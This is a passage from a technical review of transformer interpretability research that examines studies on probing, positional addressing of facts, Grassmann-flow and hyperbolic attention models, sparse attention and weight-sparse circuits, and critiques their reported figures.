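The study also shows how a probe can mislead. A linear fit explained 98.5% of the variation in the character count, which could wrongly suggest that the model stores the count along a single line. The researchers made little progress at first with probes and patching because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They got a useful lead from the features of a trained dictionary. They describe the geometric analysis as time-consuming and hard to apply to concepts less orderly than a count. They also didn't work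 out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

### Finding a fact by its order of mention

When a text says "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", one would expect a model asked what Bob eats to look for "Bob". In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) argues that by the later middle layers, the vector at the end of the question points to the second fact, whoever that fact is about. The proposal is that this vector is approximately

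$$h = c + a_p,$$

where $c$ depends on the list of facts and $a_p$ is an address for the fact in position $p$. The addresses $a_1$, $a_2$ and so on are the same for every list.

If this is right, switching from a question about the first fact to one about the second should move the vector by $a_2-a_1$, regardless of the names. Zhou measured this shift in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. With new names, the shift had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.93 with the average shift from other lists. When Zhou reversed the two facts, the shift pointed in almost the opposite direction.

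When a sentence has two subjects, a name's position in the list of names can differ from the position of its fact. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the vector was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position.

Using lists of four facts, Zhou then intervened by adding the average shift, computed from other lists, to the vector at the end of a new question. In a list beginning "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth", adding the shift from the first fact to the second should make the model answer "amaranth" when asked about Petra.

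| Share of answers that matched the targeted fact | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift from other lists | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Random shift of the same length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |
| Vector from the same list with the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |
| Average shift, facts in short paragraphs | 44.5% | 42.4% | 14.0% |

The shift contains no information about amaranth, so the answer must come from the new list. This is strong evidence for a shared address in Qwen and weaker evidence in Llama. The addresses of later facts also lie closer together, and the experiments steered the models most successfully to the first fact.

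Names still matter, because the model has to use "Bob" to identify which fact the question is about. Zhou found that the name dominates the vector in early layers. Near the output, the vector mostly holds the answer. In Gemma, adding the shift worked in 44.3% of cases at one layer and in none at the next.

Once the vector contains an address, only attention can fetch the answer from another position. A later head probably uses the address in its query. Zhou's experiments change one vector at one layer and use mostly simple lists, so they don't establish how models find facts in long documents. Zhou also cites earlier research in which a position-based mechanism became unreliable in the middle of long lists, and mechanisms based on the words themselves took over.

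### Vector length

Most geometric studies compare the directions of vectors and ignore their lengths. In *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) use both. They take one token's vector, measure its cosine similarity to every vector in the passage, and check whether the similarity predicts how long those vectors are. They call the token an attracting magnet if vectors pointing the same way tend to be longer, and a repelling magnet if they tend to be shorter.

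In BERT, GPT-2 and three newer models, words such as "the" and "was" tended to be repelling magnets in early layers, but less so in later layers. The analysis used no probe, so it avoids the worry about what a probe learns.

The magnet is only a metaphor, though, because the measure is a correlation within one layer and doesn't show that one vector changes another's length. If function words have short vectors that point in similar directions, each will count as a repelling magnet even if it has no effect on the other vectors.

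Liu and colleagues did intervene, but only in BERT models fine-tuned for particular tasks. They replaced either strong magnets or the same number of random tokens with zeros and compared the damage.

| Tokens set to zero | Task | Accuracy without magnets | Accuracy without random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repelling magnets, layer 1 | Parts of speech | 6.8% | 74.0% |
| Repelling magnets, layer 1 | Sentiment | 61.1% | 77.9% |
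| Attracting magnets, layer 12 | Parts of speech | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| Attracting magnets, layer 12 | Sentiment | 69.6% | 90.4% |

They conclude that early magnets matter for grammar and late ones for meaning. The differences are large, but setting a vector to zero removes everything it contains, including the word's identity. A better comparison would remove other function words that aren't strong magnets, or change the vectors' lengths while keeping their directions. The baseline accuracies also look swapped. The paper gives 91.5% for parts of speech and 94.9% for sentiment, yet reports 94.9% on parts of speech after removing tokens at layer 10.

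### Shuffled properties and a failed reproduction

Other researchers doubt that decoding a property from vectors reveals much. In *LLMs Explain't*, published in January 2026, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues used BERT's input vectors to predict properties that people associate with words. They then shuffled the properties, which should have made them impossible to predict from the vectors. To find the highest score the method could reach, they also predicted each set of properties from itself.

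| Dataset | Real properties (ceiling) | Shuffled properties (ceiling) | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 (0.27) | 0.10 (0.13) | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 (0.22) | 0.06 (0.11) | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 (0.90) | 0.30 (0.59) | 0.01 |

On the McRae data, the shuffled score was close to its own ceiling, which shows that a method can score well above zero without finding anything meaningful. A decoding score is therefore hard to interpret without this kind of control. But the real scores were about two and a half to three times as high as the shuffled ones, so Abdelhalim and colleagues overstate the similarity when they call the scores nearly the same. In another test, they replaced the words' categories with random ones, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. A small drop was to be expected, because the other properties were still correct.

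The paper also criticises attention maps. It reports that the maps still looked linguistically structured after the researchers shuffled the tokens' vectors or added noise, and that vectors in middle layers no longer matched their original tokens. It gives no numbers for either finding. Brunner and colleagues' results on BERT only partly support the second claim, because mixing tokens rarely erased a token's identity.

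A geometric account of what attention computes can also be wrong. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and its kernel version does the same after a nonlinear transformation. In 2024, Teo and Nguyen claimed that attention performs kernel principal component analysis on the keys. If so, a trained model's value vectors should match quantities calculated from its keys.

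In *A Reproduction Study*, Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025) checked this in 10 transformer architectures and found no such match. Cosine similarity was at most 0.32 even after they aligned the vectors as favourably as possible, and two other measures of similarity were no higher. The original paper also cited a falling error as evidence, but the quantities it compared differed by a factor of about a thousand. Sarıtaş and Yıldız could reproduce another of its statistics only with adjustments the paper hadn't documented.

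A formula's resemblance to attention isn't evidence that trained models use that formula. Liang (2026) rewrites the whole transformer as differential geometry in *The Geometry of Semantic Space*, but calls that geometry "the map, not the territory". Grassmann models avoid part of this problem because their designers build the geometry into the computation instead of inferring it from a trained transformer.

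## Replacing attention with Grassmann geometry

*Attention Is Not What You Need* (Zhang, 2025) proposes a language model without attention weights. In place of each attention layer, the model pairs each token with a few nearby tokens, treats each pair as a plane, and passes a description of the planes to the rest of the network. Zhang calls the design a Grassmann flow, after the Grassmannian, the space whose points are the subspaces of a given dimension, such as the planes through the origin. The model is small and predicts text worse than a transformer of the same size. Zhang's main claim is that its workings should be easier to describe.

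### The case against a table of weights

Zhang finds it hard to combine attention maps into an account of the whole model, though anyone can look at a single map. A transformer with 12 layers of 4 heads makes 48 maps for each text, and each map has a separate weight for every pair of positions. To make and use a map, the model moves from a list of vectors, one per token, to a much larger table of relations between pairs, works on the table, and then returns to the vectors. Zhang calls this operation "tensor lifting" and blames it, as well as model size, for the difficulty of interpreting large transformers, because he sees no small set of quantities that could summarise what all these tables do together. Attention rollout and Kamath and colleagues' tracing of individual heads both ran into this difficulty when they combined layers.

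Zhang wants to find invariants, quantities that stay constant while other things change. Energy is a familiar example. Because it is conserved, we can calculate the speed of a falling ball without tracking every point of its fall. A plane through the origin of a 32-dimensional space takes 60 numbers to specify, however long the text is. Mathematicians know how to measure the distance between two such planes and which algebraic rules their coordinates obey. If tokens could exchange information only through planes, researchers might follow the planes from layer to layer as points moving over a known surface, and look for invariants of that motion.

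This is an attractive programme, but the paper doesn't prove that attention lacks a compact summary. Some summaries of attention are quite stable. For example, the ranking of tokens was largely the same across Maiorca and colleagues' 67 models.

### From two tokens to a plane

In Zhang's language models, each token has a vector $h_t$ of 256 numbers. A Grassmann layer updates it as follows:

1. **Reduction.** A learned matrix shrinks each $h_t$ to a vector $z_t$ of 32 numbers.
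2. **Pairing.** The layer pairs each position with the positions at fixed distances from it, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 tokens.
3. **Plücker coordinates.** For each pair, the layer calculates a list of 496 numbers that identifies the plane containing both reduced vectors. It can then scale the list to length 1.
4. **Projection.** A second learned matrix turns the 496 numbers into 256. The layer averages the results for the different distances to get a single vector, $g_t$.
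5. **Gate.** The layer blends the old vector with the new one, $\alpha_t \odot h_t + (1-\alpha_t)\odot g_t$. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the entries of $\alpha_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from $h_t$ and $g_t$.

After a normalising step, an ordinary feed-forward network follows.

The distances in step 2 don't depend on the text. An attention head can use a name wherever it appeared, but a Grassmann layer always uses tokens at the same distances. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) says that several older designs without attention, including MLP-Mixer and FNet, also mix positions in a pattern that stays fixed after training. In Zhang's layer, the distances are fixed but the coordinates depend on both tokens.

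If $u$ and $v$ are the two reduced vectors, the Plücker coordinates are

$$p_{ij}=u_i v_j-u_j v_i \qquad\text{for every } i<j .$$

With 32 entries in each vector, there are $32\times31/2=496$ ways to choose $i$ and $j$. With three entries, there are only three, so the calculation fits on a line. Take $u=(1,0,2)$ and $v=(0,1,1)$:

$$p_{12}=1\cdot1-0\cdot0=1,\qquad p_{13}=1\cdot1-2\cdot0=1,\qquad p_{23}=0\cdot1-2\cdot1=-2 .$$

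The coordinates are $(1,1,-2)$. Now replace $v$ with $v+3u=(3,1,7)$, which lies in the same plane:

$$p_{12}=1\cdot1-0\cdot3=1,\qquad p_{13}=1\cdot7-2\cdot3=1,\qquad p_{23}=0\cdot7-2\cdot1=-2 .$$

Adding $3u$ to $v$ leaves the coordinates unchanged, because it adds the same amount to both products in each coordinate, and these amounts cancel in the subtraction. Doubling $v$ doubles all three coordinates, but scaling the list to length 1 undoes this. The scaled coordinates therefore depend only on the plane and not on which vectors span it, except that swapping $u$ and $v$ reverses every sign. This lets the layer still distinguish the order of the two tokens.

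### What the plane leaves out

Two tokens' plane stays the same whichever pair of vectors is used to span it. This could help with interpretation, because earlier layers mix the tokens' information. If those layers had only added some of one token's reduced vector to its partner's, the plane would not change. This applies only to mixing within the pair, since information from a third token would normally tilt the plane.

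The scaled coordinates also discard something that attention uses all the time, namely how similar two vectors are. The length of the unscaled Plücker list is

$$\lVert p\rVert=\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\,\lvert\sin\theta\rvert ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors. For two identical vectors it is zero. An induction head works by finding a match, and here an exact match gives a list of zeros. If the vectors differ slightly, perhaps because they come from different positions, scaling the list to length 1 magnifies the small difference until it looks as important as any other. The network may learn to detect repetition in some other way, but the plane is a poor record of it.

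### Counting what a reader would have to inspect

Zhang's argument is partly about quantity, so the table compares counts for one attention layer with 4 heads and one Grassmann layer that uses all six distances, both on a text of 128 tokens.

| Quantity in one layer | Attention | Grassmann |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of positions | 8,256 | 725 |
| Numbers describing the pairs | 33,024 weights | 359,600 Plücker coordinates |
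| Numbers left after the constraints on each row or plane | 32,512 | 43,500 |
| Numbers from which the layer computes them | 32,768 | 4,096 |

The attention figures include each position's attention to itself and leave out later positions. The table's third row subtracts one number for each row of an attention map, because the weights in that row add up to 1. It counts 60 numbers for each plane.

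The Grassmann layer gives a shorter list of links than attention, with fewer than a tenth as many pairs. But the designer fixed those pairs in advance, so the list doesn't show what mattered in a given text. At this length, the layer also leaves more numbers to read. Its Plücker coordinates outnumber the attention weights by almost eleven to one, and even with only 60 numbers per plane, the total would still exceed the number of weights.

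Zhang's case is stronger for longer texts, because the number of attention weights grows with the square of the text's length, while the number of planes grows in proportion to it. Attention has the larger count beyond about 170 tokens if each plane counts as 60 numbers, or beyond about 1,480 tokens if each plane counts as 496.

The last row of the table gives the best argument for the design. All information passed between tokens in the layer comes from 128 reduced vectors of 32 numbers each, an eighth of the numbers available to the attention layer. The 725 planes can't vary independently, because each token takes part in several of them. But this advantage comes from the reduction in step 1, not from the planes. An attention layer whose heads all used the same 32 numbers per token would have the same advantage. And if 4,096 numbers determine all the planes, a researcher might do better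 to study those numbers directly.

Size is a rough guide to readability. A single Plücker coordinate has no definite meaning, unlike an attention weight. Rotating the 32-dimensional space and adjusting the projection matrix to match would change all the coordinates without changing the model's behaviour, as Elhage and colleagues observed for the residual stream. The rotation would preserve the distances and angles between planes, so any interpretation should be based on those.

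### The Grassmann layer is also a lift

If the trouble with attention is that it moves into a space of pairwise interactions, the Grassmann layer has a version of the same trouble. Leave out the scaling in step 3 and the constant that the projection adds. Entry $k$ of the projected vector for one pair is then

$$\sum_{i<j} W_{k,ij}\,(u_i v_j-u_j v_i)=u^{\mathsf T}A_k\,v ,$$

where $A_k$ is a 32-by-32 table of learned coefficients. An attention score has the same form. It is $x_i W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T} x_j^{\mathsf T}/\sqrt d$, with the token vectors written as rows. Both are bilinear forms, which multiply entries of one vector by entries of the other and add up the products with learned coefficients. An attention layer with 4 heads computes 4 of these for each pair of positions. The Grassmann layer computes 256.

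Its coefficients are more restricted, since they act on only 32 numbers per token and $A_k$ must change sign when its rows and columns are swapped. But these restrictions don't make the layer a different kind of operation. Zhang partly concedes this by saying that the central issue is how a model changes its representations, not whether it lifts them.

The two layers differ more in how they use the result. Researchers can freeze an attention head's weights and divide its output among the source tokens. The Grassmann layer has no weights to freeze, because the products themselves go into the output. Researchers can still calculate exactly how much of $g_t$ came from the pairing with the token four positions away, since $g_t$ is an average over the distances. Dividing that amount between the two tokens in the pair would require an arbitrary rule, as AttnLRP's division of products did.

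The gate adds another complication because each Grassmann layer multiplies the existing vector by $\alpha_t$ as well as adding to it, while a transformer layer only adds. If every gate were 0.8, about a third of the first layer's output would remain after five more layers, even before the normalising steps. Direct logit attribution, which treats the final vector as a plain sum, would need a correction for every gate.

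### Following a plane through the layers

Zhang hopes to study a trajectory on the Grassmannian, but the layer leaves the Grassmannian as soon as it averages. In four dimensions, six numbers are the coordinates of a plane only if they satisfy

$$p_{12}\,p_{34}-p_{13}\,p_{24}+p_{14}\,p_{23}=0 .$$

The plane containing the first two axes has $p_{12}=1$ and all other coordinates 0. The plane containing the last two has $p_{34}=1$ and the others 0. Both satisfy the rule. Their average has $p_{12}=p_{34}=0.5$, which makes the left side 0.25 instead of 0, so no plane has those coordinates. Averaging the coordinates of planes in 32 dimensions also generally gives coordinates that no plane has.

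The average then goes through a projection, a gate and a feed-forward network before the next layer makes new planes from new reduced vectors. A plane in one layer therefore doesn't determine a plane in the next by itself, because the new plane also depends on everything else in the token vectors. Zhang also describes the planes as comparable across layers. They have the same dimension in every layer, but the paper doesn't mention the layers sharing a reduction matrix. Unless they do, each layer's 32 numbers refer to different directions in the token vectors, and a plane that seems to move may only be the same plane in another coordinate system.

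The planes may still be readable despite these objections. A trained model might use a few recognisable planes for grammatical relations, much as the polar probe found consistent directions for subjects and objects. Zhang did not test this. Zhang suggests several summaries, such as an average plane for a whole text or a measure of how stable a plane is from layer to layer, but leaves their study to future work. Zhang also proposes looking for correlations between Plücker coordinates, the model's behaviour and patterns that people recognise. Such correlations could show what the planes encode, but finding out whether the model relies on them would require interventions.

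### Performance in Zhang's experiments

A readable model is of limited use if it predicts text poorly, so Zhang compared Grassmann models with transformers on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The models had between 12.6 and 18.2 million parameters, and each Grassmann model was slightly larger than the transformer it was compared with. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, so lower is better.

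| Model | Transformer | Grassmann | Grassmann higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers, 128 tokens | 248.4 | 275.7 | 11% |
| 6 layers, 128 tokens, other distances | 253.6 | 282.3 | 11% |
| 12 layers, 256 tokens | 235.2 | 261.1 | 11% |

These pairings come from the paper's tables, but its text compares 275.7 with a range of 241.0 to 253.6, and 282.3 with 248.4, which would put the six-layer gap anywhere from 9% to 14%. Zhang concludes that the gap seems to narrow as models get deeper, but it doesn't narrow in the tables, and the deeper models also worked with longer texts.

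An 11% gap is a respectable result for a model that can't select which tokens to draw information from. Its limited reach may account for part of the gap. If each of six layers uses distances up to 16, information can travel at most 96 tokens, so the start of a 128-token text can't influence the end.

The reach may be even shorter. The paper gives one set of distances as 1, 2, 4, 8, 8 and 8, and repeating the 8 makes most sense if each layer uses a single distance. Information would then travel 31 tokens through six layers, and 86 of 256 tokens through the twelve-layer model. The 725 pairs counted earlier would be the total for all six layers of the other model, which would make the count considerably more favorable to Zhang.

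The Grassmann layer's running time grows in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length. But Zhang's version was slower than the transformer at every length up to 256 tokens. Zhang attributes this to a lack of optimised software.

Zhang also tested natural language inference on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. A classifier built from Grassmann layers scored 85.38% on the test set, and one built from attention layers scored 85.11%. SNLI's standard test set has roughly 10,000 pairs, so the difference is about 27 pairs. With a test set that size, the choice of pairs alone would typically move each score by about 0.35 points, more than the 0.27 points between them, so the result is best read as a tie.

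Both classifiers still depended on attention, because their input came from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, whose attention layers had already mixed information between the tokens. The experiment shows that a Grassmann layer can replace attention in the last step of a model that uses attention in its earlier layers.

### A reproduction with a stronger transformer

alphaXiv (2026), in *Attention Is Not All You Need*, repeated both experiments. It trained each kind of language model with 6 and 12 layers, on texts of 128 and 256 tokens. The best transformer reached a perplexity of 168.68 and the best Grassmann model reached 244.61, a gap of 45%.

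The best transformer and the best Grassmann model both had 12 layers, but the transformer worked with texts of 256 tokens and the Grassmann model with texts of 128. The Grassmann model's 244.61 was the best score of any Grassmann model in the reproduction, so the 12-layer version with 256 tokens can't have done better, and the gap at that size and length was at least 45%. The gap may have been smaller at 128 tokens.

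alphaXiv's results differ from Zhang's mainly for the transformers. alphaXiv's best Grassmann model was somewhat better than any of Zhang's, but alphaXiv's 12-layer transformer with 256 tokens scored 168.68, where Zhang's scored 235.2. Zhang trained both kinds of model with the same settings, which can favour one kind if the settings suit it better. The reproduction suggests that Zhang's transformers were a weak baseline, and that the Grassmann models came within 11% of them largely for that reason.

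The reproduction is more favorable to Zhang on SNLI. With classifiers trained from scratch, the Grassmann model scored 71.25% and the transformer 66.71%. This 4.54-point lead is much too large to come from the choice of test pairs, but alphaXiv gives only one score for each model, so different random starting values might change it. Both models also scored far below the 85% that Zhang's classifiers reached with DistilBERT. The result is still some evidence that a model can compare two short sentences without attention weights, though short sentences suit a layer that only uses tokens a few positions away.

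### Which way the pairs point

The paper describes pairing position $t$ with position $t+\Delta$, which comes later in the text, and calls this causal and consistent with left-to-right prediction. This is a puzzling error in the description, since causal pairing in a left-to-right model would use earlier positions.

The difference would invalidate the experiment. At position $t$, the model has to predict token $t+1$. With a distance of 1, the layer would combine $z_t$ with $z_{t+1}$, which comes from that token. The plane doesn't fully determine $z_{t+1}$, but it leaves little doubt about which of some 30,000 tokens produced it. A model trained this way should learn to identify the next token from the plane, and its perplexity should fall close to 1.

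Zhang's Grassmann models had perplexities between 261 and 282. Judging from these scores, the code most likely pairs each token with earlier ones, and the description is wrong to pair it with later ones.

The parameter counts also suggest that the code and the description differ. As the paper describes them, the reduction, projection and gate have about 267,000 parameters per layer, while the attention layer they replace has 263,000. Over six layers, the Grassmann model should therefore be larger by about 20,000 parameters. The reported difference is about 410,000, enough for an additional 256-by-256 matrix in every layer. Neither discrepancy affects the geometric argument, because pairing with earlier tokens gives the same number of planes. But anyone interpreting a trained Grassmann model should work from its code.

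### Hyperbolic attention

A less drastic way to bring geometry into a model is to keep the attention weights and change how a head compares tokens. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (Gulcehre, Denil and colleagues, 2018) does this with hyperbolic space, a curved space in which the amount of space grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 63 on a flat sheet and about 69,000 in a standard hyperbolic plane. Trees also grow exponentially, since each level has several times as many branches as the one before, so hyperbolic space can hold a hierarchy without crowding it.

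In place of the dot product, Gulcehre and colleagues base the weight on the hyperbolic distance $d_{\mathbb H}$ between a query and a key,

$$\alpha_{ij}=f\bigl(-\beta\,d_{\mathbb H}(q_i,k_j)-c\bigr),$$

where $\beta$ and $c$ are adjustable numbers. The function $f$ can be an exponential, which leads to the usual softmax, or a sigmoid, which lets several tokens have large weights at once. The researchers reported better results than with ordinary attention on translation, questions about images and tasks on networks of linked points, most clearly in small models.

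Later versions take the same approach. *Fully Hyperbolic Neural Networks* (2021) computes the weights from a squared distance. *HELM* (2025) extends hyperbolic models to large-scale language training and describes several earlier forms of hyperbolic attention as equivalent. The survey *Hyperbolic Large Language Models* (2025) explains that different parts of a hyperbolic model can use different curvatures, strong for fine local relations and weak for broad categories.

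Distances may be easier to interpret than dot products if the data form a hierarchy, but the model still produces a table of weights for each head, and the question of what those weights mean remains. Hyperbolic space also makes the weights harder to interpret. To average the value vectors, Gulcehre and colleagues multiply each weight by a factor $1/\sqrt{1-\lVert v\rVert^2}$, which grows as the vector $v$ approaches the edge of the space, at length 1. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.5, and another has a weight of 0.4 and a value vector of length 0.95. The factors are 1.15 and 3.20, so after rescaling the first token supplies 35% of the average and the second 65%, even though the first had the larger original weight.

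## Models designed with structure meant to be read

Grassmann flows and hyperbolic attention change how tokens interact. Other designs restrict which tokens may exchange information, where each part of a layer writes its output, or how many connections a neuron may have. Their designers argue that ordinary training rewards good predictions whether or not people can follow how the model computes them. Researchers have to reconstruct the computation afterwards, often with tools that add errors. If a model can't spread an operation over many parts, there is less to reconstruct, though the visible structure must still reflect what the model computes.

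### Attention weights of exactly zero

Sparsemax replaces softmax, whose weights are always above zero, with a function that can give exact zeros. It takes a head's scores $s$ and picks the closest valid list of weights:

$$\text{sparsemax}(s)=\arg\min_{p}\,\lVert p-s\rVert^2\quad\text{where all } p_j\ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_j p_j=1 .$$

Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with the number chosen so that the resulting weights add up to 1. For scores of 1.2, 0.8 and 0, the number is 0.5, which leaves weights of 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Entmax is a family of functions with one adjustable setting, which gives softmax at 1 and sparsemax at 2, and can go higher. Any setting above 1 can give exact zeros if the scores are far enough apart.

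| Function | Score 1.2 | Score 0.8 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Entmax at 1.5 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Sparsemax | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |

An attention map with only a few nonzero weights looks easier to read. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether it is also a better guide to which words matter. They trained LSTM and small transformer classifiers with softmax or sparsemax, then compared attention weights with gradients, as Jain and Wallace had done. They made this comparison for both the input words and the internal vectors that the attention layer combines. The table gives the rank correlations.

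| Dataset and model | Words: softmax | Words: sparsemax | Internal vectors: softmax | Internal vectors: sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews, LSTM | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Long film reviews, transformer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| News topics, LSTM | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| News topics, transformer | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Short film reviews, LSTM | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
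| Short film reviews, transformer | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Sparsemax nearly always made attention a better guide to which internal vectors the model used. In the LSTMs this is almost guaranteed, because a vector with a weight of zero can't affect the output, so its gradient is zero. But in four of the six comparisons sparsemax made attention a worse guide to which words the model used, probably because the vectors blend information from several words.

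Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may encourage a model to spread information over more vectors, but their measurements don't clearly support this. Their measure of how many words influence each vector fell slightly with sparsemax in five of six comparisons. They also write that the influence of words on the output became more dispersed as attention became sparser, but the correlations they report, from −0.41 to −0.94, imply the opposite. The safer conclusion is that exact zeros didn't make attention a reliable guide to which words the small classifiers they tested used. They also cite a 2020 study by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity did help with explanation.

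### Closing most of the links in a trained model

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* retrains a finished language model to use fewer attention links. Each attention weight $a_{ij}$ gets a binary gate, and the probability that it opens depends on the query and key. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near a chosen target. A closed gate removes a token's contribution without increasing the other weights, so the head does not need an attention sink.

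In GPT-2, only 0.22% of links stayed open, far fewer than one per position in an average head. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open. The loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss, therefore rose by about 2% and 4%.

The researchers measured readability by using activation patching to count the parts needed to account for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse version needed 9 attention heads and the original needed 61. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

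In a toy model that adds two-digit numbers, ordinary attention scatters information about each digit over all the positions. A model trained with the penalty first attends to the two digits it has to add and then, in the next layer, to the carried digit, only if there is one.

This is better evidence than how an attention map looks, because the researchers intervened on the heads they counted. However, the shorter explanations describe the retrained model, which may reach the same answers in a different way from the original. The researchers also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

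### AILA and attention entropy

In a localist model, each unit stands for one recognisable thing, whereas ordinary models spread each concept over many units. Diederich (2025), in *AILA*, proposes a locality setting between 0 and 1 that makes a transformer more localist. The method divides the text into blocks, in this case five consecutive words each, and penalises attention between blocks during training. A reader should then be able to see which block a prediction drew on.

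Diederich measured readability mainly by attention entropy,

$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log_2 a_{ij},$$

which is 0 bits if a head puts all its weight on one token and 3 bits if it spreads the weight evenly over eight. The third column of the table converts entropy into the number of tokens that would give the same value if they shared the attention equally.

| Locality setting | Entropy | Equivalent number of tokens | Perplexity |
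|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no restriction) | 7.18 bits | 145 | 4.66 |
| 0.6 | 7.14 bits | 141 | 4.65 |
| 0.8 | 7.01 bits | 129 | 9.81 |
| 1 (fully localist) | 5.36 bits | 41 | 8.51 |

Diederich recommends a setting of 0.6 as improving interpretability without reducing performance, but entropy has hardly changed at that value. Attention becomes noticeably more concentrated only at the top of the scale, where perplexity is 83% higher, and even there it is as spread out as if it were divided evenly among 41 tokens. Diederich also presents the setting as one users can change without retraining, but the prediction experiments used a separately trained model for each value.

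The perplexities are hard to believe. With two layers and 23 million parameters, the unrestricted model predicted the exact next word 84% of the time from a vocabulary of 43,411. In alphaXiv's reproduction of Zhang's work, a 12-layer transformer had a perplexity of about 169 on a similar amount of Wikipedia text. The entropy is also suspicious. Diederich measured it on 200-token samples. If each position could attend only to itself and earlier tokens in the sample, average entropy couldn't exceed about 6.2 bits, yet most of the values are above 7. Both results would make sense if the model had access to the words it was supposed to predict.

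Even if the numbers were sound, low entropy would not show that attention is faithful, because an inactive head that gives all its weight to an attention sink has an entropy of zero. The paper's other measure, "pointer fidelity", records how much attention falls on chosen anchor positions within the blocks, so it would be high even for a model that attended to the anchors but didn't use the information there. Diederich didn't test what happens when the attended words are removed, or whether people understand the model better, though the paper recommends studies with human experts.

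### The Dual-Stream Transformer

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream in two, because a single stream makes it hard to tell whether attention or a feed-forward network supplied a piece of information. Attention writes only to a token stream, which starts as the token vectors. Feed-forward networks write only to a context stream, which starts at zero. Queries, keys and feed-forward networks read the sum of both streams, but value vectors come from the token stream alone.

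A stricter version freezes the token stream at the original token vectors and puts everything the model computes into the context stream. This addresses the problem of blended vectors, because a head that gives a position a weight of 0.4 copies only from that position's own word. Other words can still affect where the head attends, since queries and keys are computed from both streams. An induction head could still work, because an earlier head can record "Marie" in the context stream without changing the plain vector for "Tobler" that the induction head copies.

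The design also restricts how heads combine, since operations spread over several heads are hard to read from any one map. With dense mixing, as in an ordinary transformer, the matrices that produce values and outputs can combine any parts of the vector. With independent mixing, each head works only on its own part. Kerce and Fox recommend an intermediate option, Kronecker mixing, in which a single number sets how much of one head's vector passes to another. With 6 heads, this requires 36 numbers, few enough for a person to inspect, while a dense matrix has 266,256.

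| Mixing | Loss | Increase in loss | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.42 | | |
| Kronecker in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% | 6% |
| Independent in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% | 8% |
| Independent in attention and feed-forward networks | 2.62 | 7.9% | 22% |

These models have about 29 million parameters and were trained on grade-school teaching materials, which are more regular than most text. The table omits part of the increase in loss, because its dense model already has two streams. In a separate comparison, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. Freezing the token stream as well did not raise it further (2.66).

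The evidence that these models are easier to read is weaker than the evidence on how their structure affects performance. Removing the token stream raised the loss by 36% and removing the context stream raised it by 9.5%, so the model needs both, but this doesn't show that the streams do the separate jobs their names suggest. In a model with independent attention heads, one head found the earlier mention that a pronoun refers to in 48.3% of cases, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the dense model. This suggests specialisation, but the best coreference head that Clark and colleagues found in BERT, an ordinary model, scored 65% on different data.

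Kerce and Fox also multiplied all attention scores by up to 16 before the softmax, which pushes nearly all of a head's weight onto one token. This should ruin the predictions of a model that depends on blending many tokens. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense mixing and 27% with independent attention heads. They conclude that the models have learned discrete algorithms that pick out particular tokens. But the dense model did nearly as well as the recommended Kronecker model, and the model with independent heads did worst, so the result gives little support for the restrictions. The increases are also larger than they seem, because a 27% rise in this loss raises perplexity by 67%.

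They didn't test whether the frozen version's attention maps predict the effect of removing words better than an ordinary model's do, though that is the most relevant test for this version.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restrict the model's weights but not its attention patterns. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep shrinks during the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, so the model can't easily spread a concept over hundreds of neurons.

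The OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations. They defined a circuit as a set of individual neurons and channels with the nonzero weights that connect them. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average value. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall prediction loss.

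One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

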